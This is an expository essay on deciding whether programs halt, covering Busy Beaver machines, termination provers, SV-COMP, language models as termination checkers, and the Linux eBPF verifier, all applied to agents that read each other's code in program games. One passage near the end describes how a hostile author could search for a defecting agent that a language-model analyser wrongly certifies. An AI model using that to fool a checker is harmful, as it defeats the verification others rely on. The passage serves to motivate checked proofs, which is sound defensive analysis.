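The same reduction leaves about 33 billion six-state machines. Some of them stop, but only after too many steps to simulate one by one. Blanchard and colleagues' lower bound for S(6) is a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s. Researchers prove that such machines stop by finding rules that skip huge numbers of steps at a time.

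BusyBeaverWiki, which the volunteers maintain, lists 1,458,704 unsettled six-state machines in May 2023 and 608 on 30 October 2026, counting machines as one when it is known that either all of them halt or none do. Language models have sped up the recent work. In August 2026, mxdys used one to produce proofs for 20 machines, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for that month. Two of the proofs had been confirmed by the time of the report, and the other 18 were still under review.

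One of the 608 is Antihydra, which researchers isolated in June 2024. According to the volunteers' site bbchallenge, it computes a sequence that starts at 8 and increases by half at each step, dropping any fraction, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. Antihydra stops if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

One can follow this with a counter that starts at 0, goes up by 2 for each even number and down by 1 for each odd number. The machine stops if the counter reaches −1. Suppose that odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails. The probability P(n) of ever reaching −1 from a count of n then satisfies

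P(n) = ½ P(n − 1) + ½ P(n + 2),

and the solution that starts at 1 for n = −1 and shrinks towards 0 is P(n) = 0.618ⁿ⁺¹, where 0.618 is (√5 − 1)/2. Researchers have followed the sequence for 2³⁸ terms, by which time the counter had passed 2³⁷. By this estimate, the chance that Antihydra ever stops is below 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

That is overwhelming evidence if the sequence behaves like coin tosses, but nobody has proved that it does. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can assign probability 1 to a machine halting when a proof shows it doesn't. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* still lists the problem as unsolved and relates it to Mahler's Z-number problem, a long-standing question about the powers of 3/2.

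The difficulty of Antihydra doesn't fit neatly under computability, compute or opacity. The halting theorem does not apply to a single machine. Antihydra is not opaque either. Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* compares reading a machine's table to describing a pocket calculator by its transistors, but researchers also have a higher-level description of Antihydra, which takes two sentences. More computing power would help only if the machine stops after all, or if a search could find a proof that it never does. Otherwise, somebody needs a new idea in number theory. These difficulties don't matter for an agent with a time limit. If an agent runs Antihydra for a million steps and cooperates unless the machine has stopped, anyone can predict that the agent will cooperate.

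### Machines that encode famous problems

Other machines are hard to analyze because people designed them to search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture. A machine with only 25 states can do this for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Proving the value of S(25) would therefore also settle Goldbach's conjecture.

A new proof can settle whether such a machine halts. A 744-state machine halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false. A September 2026 preprint by Joseph M. Shunia, listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), reduced this to 120 states. Two months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians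 confirmed the proof with several checkers, so both machines run forever.

For some machines, the usual axioms cannot provide such a proof. One machine with 748 states searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the value of S(748) either.

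### Almost all programs

Only 608 of the 33 billion cases were left unsettled, which suggests that hard programs are rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) proved a similar result in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*. They describe a set of programs on which a fast algorithm decides halting, and show that the share of n-state programs in this set approaches 100% as n grows.

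Their Turing machines have a tape with a left end. If the head tries to move left from the first cell, it falls off and the computation ends, which they do not count as halting. Suppose a program with a million states is chosen at random, with every table equally likely. It will probably enter a new state at each of its first 100 steps, since the chance of a repeat in that time is only about 0.5%. Each time the machine enters a new state, it uses a table entry that it has never used before, and half of all possible entries move the head left. So until a state repeats, the head is equally likely to move left or right at each step, regardless of its earlier moves.

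Half of these random walks fall off on the first move, and about 92% fall off within 100 steps. By a theorem of George Pólya, the share approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. The algorithm therefore runs an n-state program for n steps. If the program halts or falls off before repeating a state, the algorithm can give an answer. Otherwise, it can return "unknown".

The theorem is correct, but it reveals little about computation because nearly every program crashes before doing anything interesting. It also depends on details that programmers would regard as minor. If the head falling off the tape counted as halting, almost every program would halt instead of almost none. The five-state machines use a tape that is endless in both directions, so the head can't fall off and the proof doesn't work. Hamkins and Miasnikov leave that case open. They also point out that if every text counted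 as a C++ program, almost all programs would be trivial because they would contain syntax errors.

Alexander Rybalov, in *On the strongly generic undecidability of the halting problem* (2007), proved that no algorithm can do this if the undecided programs must become rare exponentially fast. Suppose that an algorithm always stopped, never gave a wrong answer, and returned "unknown" on at most one in 2ⁿ of the n-state programs. Take any five-state machine and add 95 states that it never enters, with arbitrary table entries. In Hamkins and Miasnikov's model, these padded copies make up about one in 10²⁶ of all 100-state programs. The algorithm returns "unknown" on at most one in 10³⁰, so it must decide some of the copies. A padded copy halts if and only if the original does. This works for a machine of any size with enough padding, so running the algorithm on one copy after another until it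 gave an answer would solve the halting problem. The argument applies to either kind of tape.

### Opponents are not random samples

All of these results count every table equally, but nobody chooses an agent at random. A random machine that falls off its tape after three steps has not read its opponent's text and will never return a move. In a program game, an author picks a program to get a particular score and may know which analyser the opponent uses. Even if that analyser returns "unknown" or a wrong answer for only one program in a billion, an author who finds such a program can exploit the failure in every game. A low failure rate on random programs therefore gives no protection against an opponent who has looked for the failures.

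Opponents can also be much easier to analyse than random programs because people choose them. CONTRARY's low score against a cautious opponent shows why an author might prefer a simple program. "Return Cooperate" is a tiny fraction of all possible programs, but a sensible author might well choose it. Before relying on a claim about typical programs, a player needs to know who wrote the programs it is based on and what those people wanted. For instance, programmers want their device drivers to finish, which is one reason tools can often prove that they do.

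## Windows device drivers and the tools that prove programs stop

Device drivers are the programs that let an operating system use hardware such as a keyboard or a serial port. Unlike the five-state machines, they are written by people trying to make them work. Windows uses a driver by calling one of its dispatch routines and waiting for the routine to return. If the routine loops forever, the device stops responding, and the whole computer may too. Whether a routine always returns is a semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every driver.

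Twenty years ago, Microsoft had a tool that could often determine whether a real driver's routines would finish. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006) introduced it in *Terminator* as the first termination prover to handle ordinary C programs of more than 20,000 lines. They ran it on 23 Windows drivers, which they describe as having 5,000 to 35,000 lines each, and found 8 bugs that could keep a routine from returning. The runs took between 5 seconds and 44 hours.

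### A number that keeps falling

The usual way to prove that a loop stops is to find a ranking function, a number computed from the program's variables that falls on every pass through the loop and can't go below a fixed minimum. Turing proposed the method in 1949. In the loop "while x > 0, subtract 1 from x", the ranking function is x.

Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, use a loop much like this one, where x, y and z can start as any whole numbers:

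```
while x < y:
    if z > x:   x = x + 1
    otherwise:  z = z + 1
```

Here is what happens if x and z start at 0 and y is 2.

| Pass | x | z | y − x | x − z | What the pass does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Raises z |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | Raises x |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Raises z |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | Raises x, and the loop stops |

Neither y − x nor x − z decreases on every pass. The single ranking function (y − x) + max(0, y − z) does, taking the values 4, 3, 2, 1, but finding it requires noticing that z stops mattering once it reaches y. Finding one function that covers all the loops in a large driver is much harder.

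Terminator instead used several simple measures and proved that between any two passes through a loop, however far apart, at least one measure had fallen. In this loop, if x has risen between the two passes, y − x has fallen. Otherwise, every pass in between raised z, so x − z has fallen. Both measures have lower limits, because y − x stays above 0 inside the loop, and a pass that raises z never takes x − z below −1.

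This is enough to prove that the loop stops, using Ramsey's theorem. If the loop ran forever, we could label each pair of passes with a measure that fell between them. Ramsey's theorem says that if every pair in an infinite collection gets one of finitely many labels, some infinite subcollection has the same label on all its pairs. One measure would therefore keep falling along an infinite series of passes, which is impossible for a whole number with a lower bound.

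A loop can run forever even if each pass lowers one of several measures. For example, a loop might continue while x and y are both above 0 and, on each pass, move 1 either from x to y or from y to x. Every pass lowers x or y. But if both start at 5 and the loop alternates between the two moves, they return to 5 after every two passes and the loop never stops.

### Using failed proofs to find the next measure

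Terminator found its measures one at a time. It started with an empty list and tried to prove that every trip around the loop lowered something on the list. This failed at once and produced a counterexample, such as the path that raises x in the loop above. A second program then looked for a ranking function for that path alone, a much easier problem, and found y − x. Terminator added it to the list and tried the proof again. The next failure would be the path that raises z, which leads to x − z. With both measures on the list, the proof succeeds. If Terminator couldn't find a ranking function for some path, it reported the path as a possible bug.

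Checking the list was the hard part, and Cook and colleagues report that Terminator spent practically all its time on it. Terminator did the check by rewriting the program. The new version saves a copy of its variables at some arbitrary moment, compares them with the current values on later passes, and jumps to a line marked ERROR if no measure on the list has fallen. The list is good if the program can never reach that line. This turned a question about endless runs into one that Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier, a tool for proving that drivers can't reach a given line, could already attempt.

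One of Terminator's test programs calls the Ackermann function, a recursive function with two inputs that grows extremely fast. Its value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits, and the program computes it by adding 1 at a time, so no computer could finish the calculation. Terminator still proved that the function always stops, using the two inputs as the measures. When the line that lowers the first input was removed, Terminator failed to find a proof and returned a path that could repeat.

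An analyser that only runs an agent for a million steps would return "unknown" here. But the proof would be of little use to a player whose opponent has a time limit, because an opponent that computes this value before cooperating will never move in time. The player needs to know how many steps the opponent takes. A single ranking function that falls by at least 1 on each pass limits the number of passes to the distance from its starting value to its floor. A list of several measures gives no such simple limit.

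### What Terminator found in the drivers

Cook and colleagues give results for each of the 23 drivers. The smallest had about 1,000 lines, fewer than the range in their shorter paper suggests. These six drivers show how much the results varied.

| Lines of code | Run time | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 5,500 | 34 hours | 1 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 68 minutes | 0 | 2 |
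| 16,000 | 24 minutes | 1 | 4 |
| 34,000 | 32 hours | 0 | 5 |
| 35,000 | 44 hours | 2 | 10 |

Three drivers took 96% of the total time, and the other 20 took less than five hours combined. One of the three slow drivers had only 5,500 lines, so length alone doesn't determine the time needed.

Terminator raised 65 false alarms along with the 8 real bugs. Most of the false alarms came from loops that walk along a linked list, a chain of records in which each gives the location of the next. The program that searched for ranking functions could work with numbers but not with the length of such a chain. Other false alarms came from operations on individual bits, which Terminator only approximated. An alarm was therefore closer to "unknown" than to "this code can run forever", and a person had to check it, though the drivers' developers could usually recognise these false alarms easily.

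Even so, Terminator cleared most of the code. It needed an argument for termination at 672 points in the 23 drivers, chosen so that every loop and every recursion passes through one. Terminator raised no alarm at 599 or more of these points, and none in seven of the drivers.

The bug in the 5,500-line driver was in a routine that reads from a serial port. The routine requests one byte from another driver, adds the number of bytes it received to a counter, and repeats until the counter reaches a target. It stops early if the other driver returns an error. But if the other driver reports success and delivers 0 bytes, the counter doesn't move, and the routine may loop forever. Terminator returned a path of 2,531 steps that led into this loop, and the Windows kernel team confirmed the bug.

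People reading the routine could easily have assumed that a successful call transfers at least one byte. Terminator didn't rely on that assumption because the Static Driver Verifier surrounds a driver with a simplified model of Windows, which can call the driver's routines in any order. An agent that waits for an opponent's reply could contain the same bug, and its author would want a proof that covers every possible reply.

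### "Not always impossible"

By 2011 Terminator's developers were arguing that many people had drawn too strong a conclusion from Turing's theorem. Vardi (2011), then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, quotes their claim that "in contrast to popular belief, proving termination is not always impossible". He points out that they hadn't solved the halting problem, since their method isn't guaranteed to stop, but he was impressed by how well it worked on real programs. His explanation is that most of these, "if they terminate, do so for rather simple reasons", because programmers almost never think of deep ones.

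His contrasting example is the Collatz problem. A program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. The program is only a few lines long, but when Vardi wrote, nobody had proved that it always stops. A programmer who needed a loop to read bytes from a serial port would not write one like that.

Vardi concluded that computer scientists should give up their "unsolvability phobia", and added that engineering provides confidence rather than mathematical guarantees. This slightly understates what termination provers do, because a proof that a loop stops is a guarantee, at least for the model of the program the prover used. Experience gives confidence about how often the prover will succeed on new programs.

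### How good the tools are now

The main test of such tools is the annual Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on its fifteenth edition, which had 2,146 termination tasks. In each task, the tool has to determine whether a C program stops on every input. The organisers allow 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task.

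A tool earns 2 points for a correct "terminates". It earns 1 for a correct "doesn't terminate", but only if it also supplies a witness, a description of an endless run, that a separate program confirms. "Unknown" earns nothing. A tool loses 16 points for reporting an endless loop in a program that always stops, and 32 for certifying that a program stops when it can run forever. Answering is therefore better than "unknown" only if the chance of being wrong is below 1 in 17, a much stricter limit than the two-thirds error rate that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma could tolerate.

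These were the top three tools in 2026:

| Tool | Score (maximum 3,734) | Correct, with points | Correct, witness not confirmed | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,368 | 1,780 | 162 | 1 | 203 |
| UAutomizer | 2,616 | 1,558 | 5 | 0 | 583 |
| AProVE | 2,077 | 1,011 | 42 | 0 | 1,093 |

PROTON gave the right answer on 90% of the tasks and made one mistake, a false alarm. However, the competition doesn't require proof for the answer "terminates". In 2026 the organisers tried out a format for such proofs, but the results didn't affect the scores. According to a study from Meta, PROTON searches rigorously for endless loops but falls back on "high-confidence" checks when it finds none, so in some cases its "terminates" is a very good guess rather than a proof. UAutomizer, which builds proofs, left more than a quarter of the tasks unanswered.

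### Language models on the same programs

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five language models all 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025. The models received the program and a standard prompt, with no special training. Each had to return a verdict, plus a witness if it judged that the program could run forever.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers also tried a voting rule. They took ten answers from a model and accepted the verdict only if all those that gave one agreed. Otherwise they recorded "unknown". With voting, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third in the 2025 competition, behind PROTON. (These scores can't be compared with those in the 2026 table, since the tasks changed.)

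The voting rule greatly raised the scores of weaker models. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before answering, went from −5,145 to 546, and Qwen3-32B went from 225 to 2,895. Disagreement among a model's ten guesses suggests that it is unsure, and the scoring rewards giving no answer in those cases. GPT-5 had much less need of the rule, since its ten answers disagreed on only 3% of tasks, compared with 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23% for Qwen3-32B.

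The researchers also report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. On single answers, GPT-5 scored 0.98 for programs that stop and 0.97 for programs that can run forever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and 0.96, and GPT-4o scored 0.73 and 0.49.

The models did much worse at proving their answers. When they correctly answered that a program could run forever, the checker accepted only 41.4% of GPT-5's witnesses and 40.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. GPT-5's witnesses were all in the right format, but the rejected ones described runs the checker couldn't confirm. The rejections barely affected the overall scores, because an unconfirmed witness loses only 1 point and a correct "terminates" earns 2 without any proof.

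Some of this gap may come from the form the proof had to take. The competition's witnesses are graphs in which each node is a state of the program and each edge is a step. Sultan and colleagues instead asked for the condition on the inputs that makes the program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is 0". On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got this condition exactly right on its first attempt 87% of the time, compared with 80% for the graphs. On 40 programs with products and squares in them, its success rate with conditions fell to 77%. So on short programs the model could usually prove what it claimed in either form. The researchers also used only one checker, while the competition uses several, so the 41% is probably a little low.

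Every model scored lower on longer programs and did best on the shortest third. The median program had about 6,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). GPT-5's errors were concentrated in multi-threaded programs, where several parts run at once and their steps can interleave in many ways. It made almost none on ordinary loops, arrays and recursion.

Renaming all the functions and variables didn't change the results, which suggests the models weren't relying on having memorised the public benchmark. Both leading models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better on the same tasks.

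### Proofs of 123 software libraries

More recent work shows that language models can also write computer-checkable proofs about compiled programs, not just short exercises. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal proofs about software. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. In some cases it had to fix a bug before it could complete the proof.

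The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. The researchers started their proofs from these test programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of them and concern whether each exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs, too many to check one by one, so the proofs have to cover them all together.

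Anthropic's main claim is that formal proofs about software no longer take experts years, which used to rule them out for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, likewise calls the method too expensive for almost everyone until now. At 100 lines per working day, a person would need about 7,000 years to write 180 million, although people write much more compact proofs than Claude does. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the typical proof at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, because they are checked by Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq, which the Busy Beaver volunteers also used.

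A reader does have to understand what the theorem states. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, who work for a verification company, warn that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification. They argue that as proofs become cheaper, the difficult work moves to writing these down correctly. A loop of two lines shows the danger:

```
while x < 256:
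    x = x + 1
```

If x is an ordinary whole number, 256 − x is a ranking function and the loop stops. If the computer stores x in a single byte, x goes from 255 back to 0 and the loop runs forever. The proof that the loop stops is correct for whole numbers but doesn't apply to the program that uses a byte.

Working with compiled code removes much of this gap, because the proof is about the instructions that the machine executes, and nobody has to trust the compiler that produced them. The Anthropic proofs use a model of RISC-V, a simpler processor design than those in most laptops and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for x86, which is much more widely used and harder to model. The proof covers the complete behaviour of a Linux process running one compiled program, and experts guided the models that helped write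 it.

Avoiding crashes is also a weaker property than doing the right thing. An agent could exit normally on every input and still defect against every opponent. OpenNET reports one proof that goes further, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression code follows its published standard. A player in a program game needs this stronger kind of proof, one that relates the input an opponent receives to the move it makes.

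### Reading an opponent's code

The methods for drivers transfer to this problem quite directly. Suppose an agent can only return "Cooperate" or "Defect". It cooperates with a given opponent if it always stops and never reaches a line that returns "Defect". A termination prover can try to establish the first part, and a tool like the Static Driver Verifier can try to establish the second. Here is an agent that both could handle:

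```
agent(opponent's text):
    i = 0
    while i < length of opponent's text:
        if the word "betray" starts at position i:  return Defect
        i = i + 1
    return Cooperate
```

The number of characters left to read is a ranking function, so the agent stops after at most one pass per character of the text. It can reach "return Defect" only if the text contains "betray", so it cooperates with every opponent whose text doesn't.

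Vardi's explanation for Terminator's success also applies to many agents. An author who wants to cooperate has no reason to write an agent that stops only because of a deep fact about numbers. An answer of "unknown" also lowers the average score only slightly. If a player cooperates with certified opponents and defects against the rest, and everyone it meets would have cooperated with it, it gets 3 points for each success and 1 for each "unknown". At PROTON's 2026 rate of 203 unanswered tasks out of 2,146, it would average 2.81. The loss could be smaller, because an agent's author can run the same tool before submitting the agent and simplify any part that it can't handle, whereas nobody rewrote the competition's programs to suit the tools.

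The assumption that nobody is trying to fool the tool doesn't transfer to AI agents that reason about each other. Sultan and colleagues suggest that language models do well on SV-COMP partly because its programs resemble naturally occurring ones and weren't designed to be adversarial. They left for future work any tests on programs rewritten to mislead the models.

A hostile author can get nothing better than "unknown" from a sound tool, as with CONTRARY, but a language model that is right 99% of the time can wrongly certify a defecting agent. Suppose it does so for 1 in 100 of the defecting agents an author can devise, and that these errors are independent. An author with access to the same model can privately test 500 agents and has a 99% chance of finding at least one that the model certifies. The same weakness could affect PROTON's fallback, or any other check that is usually right but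 proves nothing.

A player can close this gap by using the language model only to find a proof and having a small, fixed program check it. If the model is wrong, the proof fails the check and the player treats the result as "unknown". On the SV-COMP tasks, a rule like this would have rejected more than half of GPT-5's correct answers about programs that can run forever. It would also have required proofs for GPT-5's answers about programs that stop, which the competition did not require.

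## The Linux kernel's check on the programs it loads

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can run small programs written in a language called eBPF. Before it runs one, a component called the verifier reads the program and tries to prove that it is safe. If the verifier cannot prove this, the kernel refuses to load the program, whereas a programmer can ignore the result of a termination prover.

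The language began as a way to filter network packets without copying each one out of the kernel. Alexei Starovoitov redesigned it as eBPF in 2014, and according to SeaHorn (2019), a program-analysis project, people now also use it for profiling, debugging and security policies. A mistake in such code can crash the kernel and take down the whole computer. Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Research Update*, add that the kernel doesn't interrupt an eBPF program to run something else, so an endless loop could make the system hang.

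### What the verifier checks

In *Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) list the semantic properties that the verifier tries to establish. A program must access only memory that the kernel has made available to it and treat each piece of data as the right type. It must also release every lock it takes, stay within a small, fixed-size stack, and finish.

The verifier goes through the program one instruction at a time, along every path. For each register (a slot that holds one number or memory address), it records the type of value and the smallest and largest values possible. Tests in the program narrow these ranges. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, a program tests whether a number is greater than 8. The verifier then sets the number's minimum to 9 on the branch where the test is true and its maximum to 8 on the other.

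The verifier also tracks a number's individual bits and combines that information with the number's range. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) gives the example of a number between 2 and 6 whose bits can only be 0100 or 0110. Those are 4 and 6 in binary, so the verifier raises the minimum to 4.

### A loop, pass by pass

This program adds up the first few entries of a table with three entries, numbered 0 to 2. The first byte of a network packet determines how many entries it adds.

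```
if the packet is empty:  return 0
n = first byte of the packet
if n > 3:  return 0
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + table[i]
    i = i + 1
return total
```

Without the first line, the verifier would reject the attempt to read a byte that might not exist. After the second line, n can be anything from 0 to 255. The third line splits the analysis into a path where the program returns 0 and ends, and a path where n is between 0 and 3. On the second path, the verifier then reaches the loop. Each row below is one visit to the "while" line.

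| i | n if the loop continues | Entry read | n if the loop ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | table[0] | 0 |
| 1 | 2 to 3 | table[1] | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | table[2] | 2 |
| 3 | Impossible | None | 3 |

The verifier covers all 256 values of the byte in four visits. It accepts the program because every path ends and every read falls inside the table.

If the programmer deletes "if n > 3", the loop can continue with i at 3, and the program would read table[3], which doesn't exist. The verifier rejects the program at that read, even if every packet that arrives begins with a small number.

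### Why the verifier always finishes

If the loop only counts, without reading the table, and n is a 32-bit number from the packet, the loop always stops but may take more than four billion passes. The verifier rejects the program after processing a million instructions. It counts an instruction each time it processes it, so a 10-instruction loop with 1,000 passes counts as 10,000 instructions. If that loop were inside another 1,000-pass loop, the total would be 10 million.

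laarmen (2019), in *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, asked whether anybody had proved that the verifier itself halts. Another reader replied with the few lines of kernel code that enforce the limit.

The verifier can save some of its budget by pruning, which means it stops following a path that reaches an instruction in a state already covered by an earlier, accepted path. If the budget runs out before the check is finished, the verifier rejects the program without knowing whether it is safe. One contributor to LWN's *Comments on "Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel"* (2019) pointed out that eBPF with unbounded loops can express any computation, but that some computations that halt can't be written as programs that pass the verifier. The contributor thought this hardly mattered to engineers, for whom a program that takes years is as bad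 as one that never stops.

### Loosening the language

Until 2019 the kernel refused every program that contained a loop. Corbet (2018) noted in *Bounded loops in BPF programs* that this excluded a wide range of useful programs. Programmers worked around the restriction by having the compiler write out the loop's body once for each pass. Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf: introduce bounded loops*, changed the kernel's verifier to simulate the passes itself, starting with kernel 5.3.

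In 2021 the kernel's developers added bpf_loop(), a function that runs a piece of code a specified number of times. The verifier checks the body as a separate function, so it doesn't have to follow every pass, but this can lose information. Wang and Zhang show a program that passed as an ordinary loop but failed when rewritten with bpf_loop(). The original loop's condition kept the counter below 16. The verifier couldn't use that limit when it checked the body alone, so it rejected a safe read.

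A third approach is to work out how the loop's variables change without simulating every pass. A session at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2019) proposed this, and Zingerman (2026) presented a working version in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*. For a loop in which i starts at 0 and rises by 1 until it reaches 1,000, the analysis calculates that i lies between 0 and 999 inside the loop, and the verifier follows the body once with that whole range. On returning to the top, i lies between 1 and 1,000, which the starting state already covers, so the verifier needs 2 visits instead of 1,000. The volunteers who settled the five-state Turing machines used the same kind of argument, in which they found a set of situations that no step leads out of.

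The method handles only variables that change by a fixed amount on each pass. If another variable changes irregularly, the verifier still has to follow the passes one by one. Because i has a wide range, every pass then looks as if it could be the last, so a loop of 1,000 passes has 1,000 apparent endings, each with a different value of the irregular variable. Zingerman's version avoids this by counting passes and allowing the exit only at the end.

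He tested the analysis on 6,705 programs. The old verifier had processed more than 10,000 instructions on 382 of them, and the new one processed less than half as many on 89 of those. But 38 programs that the old verifier accepted failed under the new one, 5 of them because they reached the million-instruction limit. Starovoitov (2026), in *Rust-BPF updates*, counts this analysis among the known building blocks but thinks the verifier still needs a more fundamental rewrite.

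### Safe programs that the kernel refuses

Jia and colleagues searched the histories of three popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that programmers had made only because the verifier rejected a safe program. In 27, the programmers split a program into smaller ones or otherwise reduced its complexity to fit the verifier's limits. In 22 they steered the compiler towards code that the verifier would accept, in 15 they restructured the code to make it easier to verify, and in 9 they worked around bugs in the verifier. One project, which speeds up a widely used caching system, needed two programs in principle but ended up with seven, and its developers also had to limit the size of the data it could handle. The kernel has since raised its limits.

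These cases come from people who persisted until their programs passed, so they show why the verifier rejects safe code but not how often. Sun gives a clear example in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, a set of kernel patches proposed in November 2025. A program checks that a number is at most 499 and then uses it to pick one byte out of 501, which is safe. In the compiled code, the check applies to a copy of the number, and the program trims the original to its lowest nine bits before using it. The verifier doesn't connect the copy with the original, so it allows for the largest nine-bit number, 511, and rejects the program.

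The verifier's error message is often little help. According to *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), it names the instruction at which the proof failed, but the program may have lost the necessary information much earlier. The programmer has to work backwards through a log of register states to find where that happened.

In Sun's system, the program's author supplies the missing proof. When the verifier gets stuck, it writes out a formula whose proof would let it continue. A solver outside the kernel, with more than 500,000 lines of code, looks for a proof, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel verifies it. Of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected, 403 passed with this help, and the largest proofs took about 3 seconds to check. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, proposes going further by having the author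 submit a certificate with facts about every loop, which the kernel would only check. His prototype covers just part of the language so far.

### Unsafe programs that the kernel accepts

The verifier is meant to be sound, but it is a large program with bugs. *SoK*, a survey of eBPF's memory safety by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, reports that the verifier has grown to more than 22,000 lines, 11 times its original size. An automated tester had reported 325 memory errors in the kernel's eBPF code since 2016, over half of them since 2023, and the programs that triggered them had all passed the verifier.

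Huang and colleagues also ran a separate, stricter analysis on 157 public eBPF programs. It could not prove the safety of 1.62% to 3.74% of their memory operations, or 37 to 85 operations in an average program, compared with 8.81% for a set of ordinary C programs. An unproved operation may still be safe. The gap between the two eBPF figures comes entirely from missing information about the kernel's own data, and the upper figure fell to 1.74% when the researchers extracted some of that information.

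Wang and Zhang write that, because of such errors, the Linux community has come to regard it as unsafe to let users without special privileges load programs. The verifier now mostly protects the kernel from mistakes by trusted users. Its record is therefore better evidence of how well it catches careless mistakes than of how well it stops deliberate attacks, and an agent that deals with strangers has to guard against both.

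### PREVAIL

Researchers have also built PREVAIL, an alternative analyser that runs outside the kernel. It differs from the kernel's verifier mainly in how it treats branches. The verifier follows each path separately unless pruning removes it, and a program with 20 yes-or-no tests in a row has more than a million paths. PREVAIL instead merges the two branches after each test. Merging loses detail, because if x is 0 on one branch and 10 on the other, the merged range of 0 to 10 includes values that never occur. PREVAIL makes up for some of this by tracking the differences between pairs of variables, so it can record that i is always less than n without knowing the value of either.

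PREVAIL's developers reported in 2019 that it had proved 191 of 192 real programs safe, each in less than 5 seconds, and that it accepted loops. A kernel developer who commented on LWN was interested but listed several obstacles. PREVAIL used a lot of memory, and its paper didn't explain how to show that a loop ends, which the kernel has to know.

Derri, Lawall and Lazri (2025), in *Performance evaluation of the Linux kernel eBPF verifier*, later compared the two on 144 of the same programs. The verifier in kernel 6.10 accepted all 144, the 2019 version of PREVAIL accepted 143, and the newest version accepted 140. PREVAIL was faster on loops with many iterations. These results overstate how capable both tools are, because the programs came from the kernel itself and from projects that write code for it, and their developers had presumably already made them pass.

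### Authors write what the checker can read

That selection effect is the most useful part of this example for agents. The verifier can't analyse every safe program, but it doesn't need to, because programmers who want their programs to run change them until it can. When the kernel fails to analyse a program, the programmer finds out before the program is in use and can revise it.

A player in a program game can create the same incentive by publishing its analyser and cooperating only with agents that the analyser certifies. Suppose an author wants to cooperate but has written an agent too complicated for the analyser to certify, and 30 of the agent's 100 opponents follow this rule. A simpler version that passes would raise the author's score from 1 to 3 in each of those 30 games, a gain of 60 points. If only one opponent follows the rule, the gain is 2 points, and the author may not bother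 to simplify the agent. eBPF authors have to write programs that pass, because every Linux kernel applies the check.

An agent whose entire code is "return Defect" is perfectly readable but doesn't cooperate. The incentive to be readable becomes an incentive to cooperate only if the player's analyser certifies that the agent will cooperate.

### The kernel is not a player

The kernel's developers set the rules and can change them. Alden (2025), in *In search of a stable BPF verifier*, reports that new kernels sometimes break eBPF programs that used to work, though the developers try to fix unintended breakages. The kernel also doesn't depend on any particular program. If it rejects a safe one, the person who wanted to run it bears most of the consequences.

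Two agents in a game are equals, and a refusal can leave both with 1 point instead of 3. Both would gain from a common standard of readability, but each may prefer that the other do the rewriting. They may also use different analysers, and then each author has to satisfy the opponent's analyser without any say in how it works.

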